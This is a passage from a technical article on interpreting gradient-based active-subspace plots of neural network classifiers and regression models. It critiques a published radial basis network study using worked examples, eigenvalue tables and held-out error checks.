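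Shuffling the targets destroys their relation to the inputs without changing the inputs or the distribution of targets. If the eigenvalues decay just as steeply with shuffled targets, the real relation did not cause the decay. This can happen because a function that varies along only one direction can fit any targets on a finite set of distinct inputs, as Parkinson and colleagues prove, and enough linear layers with weight decay will favour such a function. The comparison should include the training errors, since a network that has not fit the shuffled targets may still resemble its untrained state.

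For random starts, similar eigenvalues are not enough, because each run may have found different directions. Put the first n eigenvectors from two runs in the columns of matrices Q and Q′. The singular values of QᵀQ′ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. An angle of zero means a shared direction. For unrelated subspaces of m inputs, the squared cosines average n/m:

| Inputs | Directions kept | Average squared cosine by chance |
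|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

Two unrelated directions among 20 inputs are typically about 77 degrees apart, so an angle of 10 degrees would be strong agreement. Parkinson and colleagues report the largest principal angle, a stricter measure than the average. Large angles can mean that the networks have learned different functions, but correlated inputs or nearly equal eigenvalues can also cause them. To check whether the functions differ, one can use the first run's active variables to predict the second run's outputs on held-out data.

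The strength of the weight decay matters most when changing it alters the number of directions but not the held-out error. If the count falls from 12 to 2 and the error stays the same, the data are compatible with either network, and the penalty determined the count. Two directions would then be enough for prediction, but the underlying process may have more. The same comparison works for the number of linear layers and the width of the first layer.

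Fitting networks to synthetic targets of known rank tests the whole procedure. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) notes that the gradient matrix of a fitted model resembles that of the target function with surprisingly few samples, but this may not hold for a particular dataset and architecture. The synthetic targets should have the same sample size and noise level as the real data, because a small sample can collapse a fit onto too few directions, as a later regression example shows. They should also include a target that depends on every input, as in one of the experiments by Tansley and colleagues. A count of two directions in the real data means very little if the procedure also finds two for that target. It is much better evidence if the procedure correctly recovers ranks of 1, 2, 5 and 20 over several starts, at least for functions about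 as smooth as the synthetic ones.

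## Reading the plots of a classifier

For a classifier, you can differentiate a logit, a probability or the training loss. This choice can completely change the gradient matrix C, even for the same network and inputs. The number of classes also matters, because a linear classifier with K classes has at most K − 1 active directions.

### Logit, probability or loss

Take two classes, and let g be the first class's logit minus the second's. The probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Its derivative with respect to g is e^(−g)/(1 + e^(−g))², which equals p(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

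∇p = p(1 − p)∇g.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. Its gradient is (p − t)∇g, where t is 1 for inputs from the first class and 0 for the rest. Each outer product in C is therefore the outer product of ∇g multiplied by a weight:

| Input | Weight for the logit | Weight for the probability | Weight for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
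| On the boundary (g = 0) | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Correct, with a logit of 2 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Correct, with a logit of 10 | 1 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 |
| Wrong, with a logit of 10 | 1 | 0.000000002 | 1 |

If all the logit gradients are equal, one boundary point contributes as much to the probability's matrix as about 30 million points with a logit of 10, where the probability is saturated, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that it hardly changes. In the loss's matrix, one confidently misclassified image contributes as much as nearly 500 million confident correct ones, so a few wrong labels could determine the leading direction.

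Another drawback of plotting the loss is that it depends on the label as well as the input, so two nearly identical inputs with different labels can have very different losses. Cui and colleagues, who differentiated the loss, bound the mean squared loss after projection by twice that of the original network plus a term that falls as the share of eigenvalues left out falls. They point out that this bounds the cross-entropy, not the classification error.

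For most plots I would use the logit difference g, which does not saturate. However, it gives full weight to changes that don't affect the decision, such as a ripple between logits of 8 and 12. The probability is more suitable for studying behavior near the decision boundary, but the sample must include enough inputs there.

A single logit is a riskier choice than the difference between two logits. Suppose the two logits are x₁ + 10x₂ and −x₁ + 10x₂. Their difference is 2x₁, so the classifier's predictions don't depend on x₂, but the first logit's gradient is (1, 10), so its leading eigenvector points nearly along x₂. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) notes more generally that adding the same function to every logit can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution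 Methods, What is Best?* (2023) warns that two networks with the same predictions near an input can therefore give very different logit-based explanations.

Subtracting the mean logit from every logit solves this problem, and does no harm when it isn't needed. Weight decay on the final layer has nearly the same effect. The loss's gradients with respect to the class weight vectors add up to zero, so at convergence the weight vectors must also add up to zero, which makes the sum of the logits constant.

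### Well-separated classes

When the classes form separate clusters, few data points lie near the boundary, and the gradients of the probability nearly vanish at the data. Consider one input and two equally common classes, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The best possible classifier has a logit proportional to x, and its probability behaves as follows:

| Distance between class centres | Variance of p | Mean squared slope of p | Poincaré constant is at least |
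|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.233 | 0.040 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 0.249 | 0.0051 | 49 |
| 8 | 0.250 | 0.00021 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.0000029 | 86,000 |

The last column is the variance divided by the mean squared slope. Johnson's *Convergence of the Poincaré constant* defines the constant as the largest value this ratio can take for any function, so each function's ratio is a lower limit on the constant. Schlichting's *Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities for mixtures* (2018) proves an upper limit for two Gaussian clusters. For this example the upper limit is 1 + ¼(e^(d²) − 1), where d is the distance between the centres, and at d = 4 it is about 2 million. Both limits grow exponentially with d². If a gap contains no inputs, the constant is infinite.

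A direction with a tiny eigenvalue can therefore still account for much of the output's variance. Suppose the output is the average of two such probabilities, one for x₁ with centres 4 apart and one for x₂ with centres 10 apart, and the inputs are independent. The first eigenvector points along x₁, and its eigenvalue is 99.99% of the eigenvalue sum. But x₂ accounts for 52% of the output's variance, which a plot against the first active variable would leave unexplained.

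At a distance of 10, only about one data point in 30,000 lies within one standard deviation of the boundary, so a sample of 1,000 will usually give an eigenvalue even smaller than the true one. Using the logit avoids most of this problem. For the same classifier, its variance is 26 times its mean squared slope, compared with 86,000 times for the probability.

### Several classes

With K classes, the usual approach is to sum the gradient matrices of all K outputs, which gives the matrix E[JᵀRJ] of Zahm and colleagues with R equal to the identity. Beaglehole and colleagues average over the outputs instead, which divides every eigenvalue by K and leaves the directions unchanged. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) compared several ways to combine outputs on one synthetic and four realistic optimisation problems, and found that summing the matrices worked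 very well.

In *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct*, Trivedi and Wang (2020) summed the matrices of the class probabilities. They estimated the probabilities from neighbouring training points, took finite differences, and used the resulting matrix to measure distances for a nearest-neighbour classifier. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 4.93% with ordinary distance to 2.08%. On a set of webcam photographs, it fell from 61% to 24%. The summed matrix clearly contains information about the classes, but these tests used all of its directions, so we can't tell from them whether two would be enough. In *On Forward Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Categorical and Ordinal Responses*, Quach and Li (2021) worked on the logit scale instead and treated all classes together. They found this more efficient than comparing classes in pairs.

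The K − 1 limit applies to a linear softmax classifier, whose logits are z_k = a_kᵀx + b_k. The softmax function turns them into probabilities p_k that add up to 1. The proof has four steps:

1. The derivative of p_j with respect to z_k is p_j(1 − p_j) if k = j and −p_j p_k otherwise. By the chain rule, ∇p_j = p_j(a_j − Σ_k p_k a_k).
2. Let ā be the average of the K weight vectors. Subtracting ā from each of them does not change the expression in brackets, because the probabilities add up to 1. So ∇p_j = p_j[(a_j − ā) − Σ_k p_k(a_k − ā)].
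3. The K vectors a_k − ā add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the others. Together they span at most K − 1 dimensions.
4. Every gradient, at every input, lies in this span, so C has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues.

The same limit holds for centred logits, whose gradients are the vectors a_k − ā themselves. Raw logits can give K directions.

Any linear classifier would therefore show two directions for a three-class problem, or one for a two-class problem, no matter how many inputs it has or how badly it performs, so this is the baseline for judging a plot.

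A classifier may need fewer than K − 1 directions. If the classes are ordered along a single direction y, the logits z_k = ky − k²/2 separate any number of them, because the logit of class k overtakes that of class k − 1 at y = k − ½. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) proves a related result, that a matrix of logits with rank 2 is in principle enough to separate n classes. The ordered classifier is an example, since the ky terms and the bias terms −k²/2 each contribute one to the rank.

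A nonlinear classifier can also exceed the limit, because the directions spanned by the gradients of its probabilities can change from one input to the next. At any single input, these gradients span at most K − 1 directions, since the probabilities add up to 1.

### Four real datasets

D'Agostino and colleagues tested their radial basis network on ten classification datasets and described low-dimensional plots of four of them. The eigenvalues are those of the precision matrix P, not C. Accuracies are averaged over repeated five-fold cross-validation, and the table gives the better of the network's two versions.

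| Dataset | Samples | Inputs | Classes | K − 1 | Leading directions of P | Test accuracy | Seven other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (3 against 8) | 357 | 64 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 99.4% | 97.5–99.2% |
| Breast Cancer | 569 | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 97.8% | 95.6–97.7% |
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 97.1% | 94.9–96.7% |
| Wine | 173 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 98.5% | 96.1–98.4% |

The network had the highest average accuracy on all four datasets, but its lead over the runner-up was always less than one correctly classified sample. On Wine, the lead was a sixth of a sample. The lead was statistically significant only on Digits and Iris.

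In three of the four rows, the number of directions equals K − 1. D'Agostino and colleagues take Wine's two directions as a sign that the true factors behind the problem may be low-dimensional. But a linear classifier would also have had two, and they describe the learned boundaries as almost linear. They also observe that the network tends to find a single direction when the classes are almost linearly separable, which we would expect from the K − 1 limit when there are two classes.

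Iris is the exception, with one direction where a linear classifier could use two. The result is real, but it was already known from Fisher's linear discriminant, introduced in 1936 with this dataset. Fisher's method finds at most K − 1 directions that separate the means of K classes relative to the spread within classes. For iris, the first direction accounts for 99% of that separation because the three species lie roughly in order along it.

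For Digits, the importance scores computed from P highlight pixels where the average 3 differs from the average 8. The random forest's scores are similar, while the boosted trees' scores highlight only a few pixels. D'Agostino and colleagues treat a match with the difference in means as a sign of good scores. This is a reasonable sanity check, but correlated pixels can make the best direction quite different from the difference in means, as in their toy problem with two Gaussian classes.

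On each of the other six datasets, another method was more accurate than the radial basis network. The gap was largest for Glass, which has nine inputs, where the random forest reached 78.0% and the network 68.6%. So the tidy plots come from the problems on which the network did best and nearly every method did well.

### A shell and a three-way XOR

Synthetic data are more informative because we know which inputs matter and can calculate the best possible accuracy. D'Agostino and colleagues used two synthetic classification problems with ten inputs each, and datasets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points.

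In the first problem, one class is standard normal in all ten inputs. The other is the same except that its first four inputs must lie in a shell where the squared distance from the origin is between 9 and 16. The second problem has four classes, each made up of two clusters at opposite corners of a cube in three of the inputs. The other seven inputs are noise. This is a version of XOR (exclusive or), because the class depends on whether the signs of those three inputs agree, and no single input gives any information about the class.

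The table compares the network's test accuracy with my own calculations of the achievable accuracy. The calculations assume that the classes are equally common and that each cluster in the XOR problem has a variance of 0.5.

| | Shell | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |
| A good linear rule | 58% | 47% |
| A good two-dimensional view | 75% | 68% |
| Best possible | 97% | 78% |
| Network, 100 points | 65% | 31% |
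| Network, 500 points | 90% | 51% |
| Network, 1,000 points | 93% | 55% |

For the shell, P had four main eigenvalues at 500 and 1,000 points, which is the correct number. At 100 points there was no clear group of main eigenvalues, and the version of the network with the higher test accuracy (65%) fitted its training data perfectly, so it had mostly memorised the data.

Even with the right number of eigenvalues, the plot is not useful here. The best classifier depends only on the distance from the origin in the four relevant inputs, so every projection of those inputs onto a plane looks the same. Many points of the shell land in the middle of the plane, on top of the other class. No rule based on two linear coordinates can exceed 75% accuracy, although the network reaches 93%. Plotting the output against the distance would separate the classes almost completely.

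On the XOR problem the network failed differently: it found the relevant inputs but didn't learn to combine them well. At 1,000 points, three eigenvalues stood out from the rest, again matching the number of relevant inputs, but the accuracy was only 55%. (If 0.5 is the standard deviation instead of the variance, the best possible accuracy is 93% and the shortfall is even larger.) The other methods did no better, with the random forest reaching 54.6% and the boosted trees 50.7%.

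D'Agostino and colleagues add that the three-eigenvalue pattern is "less visible but still present" at 100 points. I doubt it means anything there. The network they show for that sample size was only 23.5% accurate on its own training data, slightly worse than guessing. Its eigenvalues more likely reflect the starting values, the penalties and chance.

The XOR problem also shows how much the choice of plane matters. By symmetry, the best classifier's gradient matrix has three equal eigenvalues, so small errors determine which two eigenvectors come first. If the plot leaves out one of the three inputs, the best achievable accuracy is 43%. Looking along a diagonal of the cube instead raises it to 68%, because one class sits in the centre and each of the other three forms an opposite pair around it.

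### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is another reason to expect about K − 1 directions in a trained classifier. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual case, which Papyan, Han and Donoho discovered in 2020. As training drives the loss towards zero, the features (the values in the last hidden layer) of all training points in a class converge to the same vector, and the K class vectors become the corners of a regular simplex. The simplex is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. It has K − 1 dimensions, so the layer must have at least K − 1 units.

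The final layer's weight vectors also line up with the class means. According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse requires training the network long after it stops making training errors, but the trend appears earlier in many architectures. *Flat oceans* (2026) measured it in small networks, 128 units wide, trained on handwritten digits. A control network without nonlinear activation did not show comparable concentration.

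If we compute C with respect to the features instead of the inputs, it has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, whether or not the features have collapsed, because the final layer is a linear softmax classifier. Collapse makes these eigenvalues equal, because the simplex is symmetric across classes. A collapsed ten-class network therefore has nine equal eigenvalues, and the rest are zero. A plot along two of the nine directions captures 2/9 of the eigenvalue sum, and the choice of those two is arbitrary. With three classes, a plane shows the whole triangle, so two-dimensional plots look unusually complete regardless of the data.

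The number of directions in the features can also be lower than K − 1. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that arrangements of lower rank than the simplex are also stable when the network has more layers. A lower number may therefore reflect depth rather than an ordering of the classes like that of the irises.

*Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* proposes that the gradient matrix helps cause the collapse. It tests this with a layered version of the recursive feature machine, which needs no backpropagation. Each layer fits a kernel model, sums the model's C over the classes, multiplies the current features by the square root of that sum, and then applies a random, untrained nonlinear map.

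After 18 layers, the features within each of the ten classes had almost completely collapsed in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Multiplying by √C produced all of the reduction in spread within classes, and the random map partly reversed it. This is expected because multiplying by √C shrinks the directions in which the fitted outputs hardly change, and members of the same class differ mostly in those directions.

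The evidence for ordinary networks is less direct. In networks trained from small starting weights, most of the reduction came from the part of each weight matrix W that WᵀW determines. The link to C depends on the proposed similarity between WᵀW and C, which the previous section showed can fail.

None of this limits the number of directions in the original inputs, because the layers before the features are nonlinear and the gradients can point in different directions for different images. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that, for image classifiers, each image is surrounded by a large subspace in which the boundary is only slightly farther away than at its closest point. A two-dimensional plot can show only a few of the ways a small change to the image could alter its class.

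### Checks on a classifier's plot

The first comparison is between the network's accuracy and a baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. D'Agostino and colleagues do not report this baseline. In their blood-donation dataset, 570 of the 748 people did not donate, so predicting "no" for everyone is right 76.2% of the time. The radial basis network reached 78.2%, which is about 15 more people classified correctly, and the best method reached 79.2%. A plot of this network therefore shows a function that predicts only slightly better than the baseline, even if its eigenvalues fall steeply.

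The study also doesn't report a linear baseline, which is just as easy to compute. The analyst can fit a softmax regression to the same training folds and compare its held-out accuracy with the network's. If the two models perform equally well, the analyst can measure the principal angles between the network's active subspace and the span of the vectors a_k − ā. Small angles would mean that the plot shows little more than the linear model. In the shell and XOR problems, all classes have the same mean, so softmax regression would learn almost nothing, and the network's accuracy there does show that it learned something nonlinear.

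Accuracy after projection measures how much of the classification survives in the plot. There are two ways to compute it:

- Replace each held-out input x with x̄ + W₁W₁ᵀ(x − x̄), where x̄ is the mean input, and run it through the original network. This measures how well the slice shown in a contour map represents the network's decisions.
- Train a new classifier, such as nearest neighbours, on the active variables of the training points, and test it on held-out points. This measures how well the two coordinates separate the classes.

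For the shell, the best classifier is right 97% of the time when it has all four inputs. Its accuracy falls to 58% when the inputs are projected onto two of the four relevant directions, because projection moves most of the shell's points towards the origin, where the classifier assigns them to the other class. A new classifier trained on the same two coordinates can reach 75%. For a nearly linear problem such as Wine, I expect both methods to stay close to the full network's accuracy.

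## Reading the plots of a regression model

A regression network has one numerical output, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between a logit, a probability and a loss. The baseline is a linear regression, which always has exactly one active direction, so a network with one direction may have learned no more than a linear trend. *A quick-and-dirty check for a one-dimensional active subspace* (2014) uses that single direction to test whether one is enough. It fits a linear regression to the inputs and outputs, scales the coefficient vector to length one, and plots the outputs against that combination of the inputs. If the points fall close to a curve, one direction is enough.

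### Ten datasets and their test errors

D'Agostino and colleagues tested their radial basis network on ten regression problems, including one time series. They report root-mean-square errors without mentioning that they rescaled the targets, but the errors show that they must have. In one synthetic problem the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so no model's error on new noisy values can average less than 1, yet the network's test error was 0.22. On the Plasma data, an ordinary neural network had a training error of 1.000 and a test error of 1.002, as we would expect if the targets had a standard deviation of 1 and the network always predicted the mean.

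With targets on that scale, one minus the squared test error is roughly the share of variance that the model explains. The table uses the better of the network's two versions. The directions are those of the precision matrix P, not C. A dash means the study does not describe them.

| Dataset | Points | Inputs | Leading directions of P | Test error | Variance explained | Best other method's error |
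|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate Cancer | 97 | 4 | 1 | 0.646 | 58% | 0.625 |
| Plasma | 315 | 16 | 1 | 0.982 | 4% | 0.987 |
| Cloud | 108 | 5 | 1 | 0.385 | 85% | 0.206 |
| DTMB-5415, first set | 42 | 21 | 1 | 0.752 | 43% | 0.745 |
| DTMB-5415, second set | 42 | 21 | 1 | 0.071 | 99.5% | 0.077 |
| Liver | 345 | 5 | More complicated | 0.895 | 20% | 0.911 |
| Boston Housing | 506 | 14 | More complicated | 0.344 | 88% | 0.336 |
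| Diabetes | 214 | 9 | – | 0.706 | 50% | 0.706 |
| Body Fat | 252 | 14 | – | 0.127 | 98% | 0.131 |
| Delhi Weather | 1,461 | 7 | – | 0.107 | 99% | 0.108 |

(The sizes come from the study's own list, which is not always reliable. It gives four inputs for Prostate Cancer, but the eigenvalue plot for that dataset has eight eigenvalues.)

The networks trained on five datasets each have one leading direction, but they explain from 4% to 99.5% of the variance. The Plasma network predicts the concentration of carotenoids and related substances in people's blood from their diet and personal characteristics. It was significantly more accurate than the other methods, yet it explained almost none of the variance. If its other directions are negligible, then plotted against the active variable, its output would form a clean curve, but the measured concentrations would form a shapeless cloud. The single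 direction describes a network that fits the data poorly, so it is little evidence about what determines the concentrations.

Cloud is a better case, with 85% of the variation explained. But a deep-learning method for ranking inputs explained about 96% (an error of 0.206), although D'Agostino and colleagues could tune it with only one random seed. The one-direction network probably missed some predictable variation in the data.

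The same caution applies to the two datasets with more complicated patterns. On Boston Housing, the network explains 88% of the variance on held-out data, so house prices plausibly depend on several directions. On Liver it explains 20%, so some of the extra directions may come from fitting noise.

### Forty-two points and 21 inputs

The second DTMB-5415 set is the ship-hull problem from the section on radial basis networks. Five of its 21 design variables have no effect on the hull's simulated resistance, while all 21 do in the first set. With five-fold cross-validation, the network trains on about 34 points at a time, but its matrix U alone has 231 adjustable entries.

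With only 34 points and 21 inputs, a direction can easily fit the training data well by chance. If the targets were random numbers, a linear regression would still explain 64% of the training variance on average (21 divided by 33), and a plot of the training targets against the regression's single direction would show a clear trend.

The two sets differ in held-out error. In the first, the network with trained centres had a training error of 0.103 and a test error of 0.783, so it had largely memorised its training points. The network with fixed centres did slightly better on the test points but still explained less than half of the variance, so its single direction is weak evidence about the hull.

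In the second set, the network explained 99.5% of the variance at points it had not seen. It could hardly have done that from 34 points unless the resistance were a very simple function of the design variables. A nearly linear function would be simple enough, because it has only 22 coefficients and the simulator adds no measurement noise. The single direction is therefore believable here, though refitting on that direction alone would test this more directly.

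### Five inputs but four directions

For real data we do not know the correct number of directions. D'Agostino and colleagues therefore also used the synthetic function from the earlier discussion of importance scores, which Jerome Friedman published in 1991,

f = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅,

with ten independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. The targets include noise with a standard deviation of 1. The last five inputs have no effect.

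Cai calls an input irrelevant if changing it never changes the function's output, whatever the values of the other inputs. By that definition, this function has five relevant inputs, but it has only four active directions because x₄ and x₅ enter only through the sum 10x₄ + 5x₅. Raising x₄ by 0.1 and lowering x₅ by 0.2, for instance, leaves the output unchanged. A function never has more active directions than relevant inputs, and it may have far fewer. For example, a linear function of a hundred relevant inputs has only one active direction.

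To find the directions, start from the gradient:

∇f = (10πx₂ cos(πx₁x₂), 10πx₁ cos(πx₁x₂), 40(x₃ − 0.5), 10, 5, 0, …, 0).

The diagonal entries of C are the mean squared slopes given earlier for x₁ to x₄, and 25 for x₅. The off-diagonal entries are 93 between x₁ and x₂, 64 between either of them and x₄, 32 between either of them and x₅, and 50 between x₄ and x₅. The entries that link x₃ to the other inputs are zero because its slope averages to zero. The matrix has four non-zero eigenvalues:

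| Eigenvalue | Active variable | Cumulative share of eigenvalue sum | Cumulative variance explained | Lowest possible test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | 0.61x₁ + 0.61x₂ + 0.44x₄ + 0.22x₅ | 54% | 69% | 0.58 |
| 133 | x₃ | 77% | 78% | 0.50 |
| 68 | −0.35x₁ − 0.35x₂ + 0.78x₄ + 0.39x₅ | 89% | 95% | 0.30 |
| 59 | 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂ | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |

The last column is the error of the best possible model that uses only the directions up to that row, with the targets scaled to a standard deviation of 1. It cannot fall below 0.20 because of the noise.

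The largest gap comes after the first eigenvalue, but the first direction alone explains only 69% of the function's variance. The third direction has about half the eigenvalue of the second but adds almost twice as much explained variance. The first eigenvector is also not the best single axis, because a straight line along the direction given by the best linear regression, with coefficients of 6.7, 6.7, 0, 10 and 5, explains 75%. That direction and x₃ together explain about 85%, so they would make a better two-dimensional plot than the first two eigenvectors.

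### One direction at 100 points, about five at 1,000

D'Agostino and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of P for the fitted networks and saw one direction with 100 data points and about five with both 500 and 1,000.

At 100 points, the network's test error was 0.570. Ordinary linear regression should have an error of about 0.57 with the 80 points in each training fold, and would have an error of 0.53 with unlimited data. The training errors also match, at about 0.49 for linear regression and 0.50 for the network. The simplest explanation is that the network had learned only the linear trend, which has one direction. The network also seems to have ranked x₄, which has the largest linear coefficient, as the most important input. The study's remark that all the models identified the five relevant inputs at 100 points does not fit this explanation, because a linear trend gives x₃ no weight except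 by chance.

The 100 data points were enough to show more than one direction. Another neural network, which learns a separate weight for each input, reached a test error of 0.447 on the same problem, lower than any linear model could achieve. The single direction therefore reflects how the first network fitted the points, probably because cross-validation chose strong penalties. An analyst who took it as a property of the data would have missed three directions.

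At 500 and 1,000 points, the test errors were 0.255 and 0.221. Both are below 0.30, the lowest error possible for a model that uses only the first three directions of C, so these networks must also have used the fourth, the difference between x₁ and x₂. Four directions are enough for a perfect fit, so the fifth eigenvalue of P still needs an explanation.

The Friedman function has five relevant inputs but only four relevant directions, because x₄ and x₅ enter only through the sum 10x₄ + 5x₅. The five eigenvalues should therefore not be matched with the five inputs. In the shell and XOR problems of the previous section, the number of leading eigenvalues equaled both the number of relevant inputs and the number of directions, so the Friedman function is the only one of the three synthetic problems that distinguishes the two counts. P could even have had only three large eigenvalues here, since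 the function is linear in 10x₄ + 5x₅ and P can have a very small eigenvalue along a direction in which the model is linear.

The fifth eigenvalue may come from noise in the targets, from an imperfect fit, or from a direction in which the bumps are narrow but their slopes cancel. Computing C for the fitted network would help to decide, because it gives the mean squared slope along (0, 0, 0, 1, −2, 0, …)/√5, the direction in which x₄ and x₅ offset each other. If that slope is close to zero, the network's output depends on x₄ and x₅ almost entirely through the sum, and the fifth eigenvalue of P has little effect on it. If it isn't, the output depends partly on x₄ and x₅ separately.

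### Changing the scale of the target

Analysts often take the logarithm of a target that is always positive and spans a wide range. The Prostate Cancer target, for example, is the logarithm of the prostate-specific antigen level. A transformation like this keeps the number of active directions but changes how the eigenvalues decay.

Let h be an increasing function whose slope is positive everywhere, and replace the output f with h(f). By the chain rule the new gradient is h′(f)∇f, so the new gradient matrix is

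C_h = E[h′(f)² ∇f ∇fᵀ].

Applying h to the target multiplies each gradient by h′(f) without changing its direction, so the mean squared slope along a direction w becomes E[h′(f)²(wᵀ∇f)²]. Because h′ is never zero, this is zero only if the slope of f along w was already zero at almost every input. The index rank therefore stays the same. Standardising the target multiplies every gradient by the same constant, so it changes neither the rank nor the shares. Capping the target can remove a direction altogether, because the slope is zero above the cap.

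For a logarithm, h′(f) = 1/f, so inputs with small outputs get much more weight. Take f = exp(2x₁ + 3 relu(x₂)), with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1:

| Output | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2,979 | 9.4 | 99.7% |
| log f | 7.26 | 1.24 | 85% |

When x₂ is positive, log f is 2x₁ + 3x₂, and when x₂ is negative it is 2x₁, so the function varies along a different direction in each half of the input space. On the original scale, nearly all the steep slopes are in the half where x₂ is positive, so the average mostly reflects that half. On the logarithmic scale the two halves count equally, and the second direction becomes visible.

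Both sets of eigenvalues are correct. A plot of log f suits a problem in which a 10% error is equally serious at every level, and a plot of f suits one in which absolute errors matter. It also matters whether the model was trained on the same scale as the plot. The rule above applies exactly when the analyst transforms the output of one fixed network. A network retrained on the transformed targets is a different function, so its eigenvalues may differ for that reason too.

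### How noise adds small eigenvalues

A trained network's output contains no random noise, but noise in the training targets affects the function it learns. This is easiest to see in a method whose predictions are linear in the targets, such as kernel regression with fixed settings. The fitted function is then the sum of a fit to the noise-free values and a fit to the noise. When C is averaged over many draws of the noise, the cross terms vanish, leaving the sum of the two fits' gradient matrices. The fit to the noise therefore adds to the mean squared slope in any direction in which it varies, including directions along which the true function is constant.

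A polynomial model shows how large the effect is. Suppose the inputs are independent and standard normal, and the model adds up a separate polynomial of degree D for each input. We can build each polynomial from Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another and which we scale to have variance 1. With n training points and noise of variance σ², each fitted coefficient has an error with variance of about σ²/n when n is large. The Hermite polynomial of degree d has a mean squared slope of d. For an input with no real effect, the noise therefore creates a mean squared slope of about

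(1 + 2 + … + D)σ²/n = D(D + 1)σ²/(2n).

With σ = 1 and n = 1,000, this is 0.003 for D = 2 and 0.015 for D = 5. The same coefficients add only Dσ²/n to the mean squared prediction error, or 0.002 and 0.005. As a model becomes more flexible, the added slopes grow faster than the added error because the extra terms it fits to the noise are wiggly. A network can therefore predict well and still have a long tail of small eigenvalues unrelated to the true function.

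Overfitting is the extreme case. On the Plasma data, a transformer designed for tables had a training error of 0.094 and a test error of 1.143, so it reproduced the training targets almost perfectly but predicted new ones less accurately than their mean would. Its gradients must largely reflect the noise. By contrast, the radial basis network, with its penalties, found only one direction. Two models of the same data could therefore differ greatly in how many directions they show, and neither count would be informative about the blood concentrations.

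Retraining on different random subsets of the data can help identify directions that come from noise, because these should change from one subset to the next, while directions that the data support should remain similar.

### Held-out error, before and after projection

Two held-out errors show how much a regression plot can be trusted. One is the error of the full model, and the other is that of a new model that receives only the active variables. To compute them:

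1. Set some of the data aside and train the network on the rest.
2. Measure its root-mean-square error on the held-out targets, and divide by their standard deviation. A value near 1 means that the network predicts little better than the mean.
3. Compute C from the network's gradients at the training inputs, and project both parts of the data onto the first one or two eigenvectors.
4. Fit a new regression from the active variables to the training targets, and measure its error on the held-out targets in the same way.
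5. Do the same for an ordinary linear regression on all the inputs.

Step 4 can use any flexible method. *Multi-fidelity data fusion for the approximation of scalar functions* (2020) fits a Gaussian process to pairs of active variables and outputs. This step compares the fitted curve with the measured targets, whereas the earlier sections' share of variance explained compares a curve with the network's own output. The Plasma network could score close to 100% against its own output and 4% against the targets.

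If the refitted model is as accurate as the full one, the directions in the plot contain all the information the network used to predict. If it is clearly worse, the plot leaves out something useful. With the Friedman function, for example, a perfect network has an error of 0.20, and the best refit on two directions has 0.50. Sometimes the refitted model is more accurate than the full one, which suggests the discarded directions were mostly noise. If linear regression is as accurate as both, the plot shows a linear trend, and any bends in the curve need separate evidence.

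The directions must be computed from the training data alone. Suppose an analyst chooses one direction by linear regression on all 42 points of a dataset like DTMB-5415, then cross-validates only the curve along it. If the targets were random, the direction would still explain about 51% of the variance on average (21 divided by 41), and the cross-validation would give a similar figure because the held-out targets had helped to choose the direction. Recomputing the direction within each fold removes this error.
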